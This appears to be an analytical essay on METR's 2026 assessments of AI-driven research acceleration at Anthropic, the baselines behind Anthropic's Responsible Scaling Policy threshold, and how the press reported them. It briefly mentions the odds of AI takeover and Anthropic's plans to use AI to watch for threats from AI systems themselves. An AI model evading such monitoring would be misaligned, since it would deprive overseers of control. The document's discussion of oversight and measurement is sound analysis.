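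The Indian Express gives more of the context, noting that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. METR's staff disagree widely about what the chart implies, putting the chance of an "intelligence explosion" starting in 2026 at anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The article also quotes a critic, Nathan Witkin, who considers METR's method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". It describes METR's trial of AI coding tools, in which developers believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. METR has since estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Yet the article says AI can complete the tasks "reliably", which is wrong for a 50% success rate.

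METR's publicity may have contributed to such misreadings. In 2025, *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the caution of METR's technical report but complained that METR's blog and social media posts had dropped the qualifications.

Coverage of METR's November report on Anthropic varied similarly. An Associated Press story carried by KSL describes the report as "peppered with caveats". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison, in which Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year appeared to match that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

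The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls it perhaps "the scariest AI report I've ever seen" and illustrates the doubling with three examples. In late 2023, she says, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo, and by late 2025 Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours. A year after that, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. These examples can't show that the last year brought as much progress as the previous two combined, because an unsolved mathematical problem and a chatbot's missing features have no common scale. Someone choosing highlights will also naturally end with the most impressive one.

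### Anthropic's twofold threshold

In most of these cases, a badly chosen baseline only produces a misleading headline, but at Anthropic it can affect what the company is supposed to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says does not seem close.

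The other way depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, in which one year brings the progress that "one would see in two years at baseline". Under the policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without them. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

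These terms keep the threshold's baseline from moving, because neither comparison lets Anthropic treat last year's AI-assisted pace as normal. The usual press summary, given by both KSL and Rodriguez, is that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as a year ago. If the company keeps its present pace until October 2027, that year-on-year comparison will show no acceleration, although the pace could still be double by the policy's standard.

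#### From "not yet" to "met"

The dispute began in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said the report neglected the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Leading indicators of progress |
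| 2 November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold | Amended share prospectus |
| 5 November | METR: one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Private version of the August report |
| 6 November | Cotra: the threshold has been crossed | METR's public report and the policy's terms |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain | Assessment of one model |
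| 10 November | Anthropic: the threshold has been met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no practical meaning, since at 1.97 times the baseline pace, two years of progress take one year and five and a half days. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was technically consistent with that figure, but it gave the public a misleading idea of how close the company was to the threshold. The private version of the August report was franker. Brinsa quotes a passage from it that reads "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". KSL reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

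#### Twice as fast as what?

The August statement and METR's later estimate for Anthropic's index also use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) paraphrases Anthropic as saying it did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's factor of 1.9 instead compares the recent pace with an earlier one.

Comparing progress with its old pace can give a different answer from comparing it with the pace it would have without AI, even if everyone accepts the same data. METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup implies that if progress is now twice the old pace, it would be 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI is making it only about 1.7 times as fast. With the same share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before AI's help alone accounted for a doubling. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its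 old pace and still be moving at less than twice the pace it would have without AI.

The policy's baseline is the *fastest* extended progress before AI contributed much, but METR's main analysis uses Anthropic's average pace before October 2025. METR concedes, as Infobae notes, that this pace may have been unusually slow. In April, Anthropic's own estimates of its earlier trend ranged from 13.6 to 15.7 index points a year. A pace of 27.2 points is double the lower estimate but only 1.7 times the higher one, so the choice of estimate alone decides whether the company has crossed the threshold.

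Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. On that reading, METR's overall estimate of about a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic at the threshold, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which meets the other main condition. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her conclusion is a reasonable best guess, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to support anything firmer.

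#### A doubling takes much more than double the work

The policy says that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates the necessary speed-up at two to three times. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of industry growth rates give a similar figure of about 3.2.

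Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour if experiment compute stays the same. Tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace steady. Cotra estimates about ten times as much labour, and notes that Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive.

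The match between the staff poll and the calculation is weaker support than it looks. Tripling the rate would take almost 16 times as much labour if labour's exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.5, and about six times as much if it were 0.6, so almost any large figure from the poll would have agreed with some version of the calculation. Still, the direction of the argument is sound, and "only" doubling the pace of progress is a much larger change inside a laboratory than it sounds.

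#### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's final position was that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and on its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This explains how it could deny one day that Mythos 5.2 met the threshold and announce the next that the company had met it.

There is a good reason to let expectations count, which is that a rule that required proof would take effect too late to govern the work it was written for. In its first filing on 26 October, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic admitted that much of its evidence on the pace of AI-driven acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend can only show a speed-up after the research behind it has finished. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that it had in the past noticed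 an acceleration only afterwards.

Expectations are also harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. On 5 November, according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to report where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic did so five days later in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Companies have legal reasons to disclose bad possibilities in a prospectus, so investors and safety researchers may read the same sentence differently.

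Under the policy, Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development and using AI to watch for security threats, including from insiders and from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to have outsiders review its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

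Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment first. The threshold may not have prompted the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing of 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. According to the newsletter, outsiders probably can't verify the delay either, because only Anthropic knew the original date.
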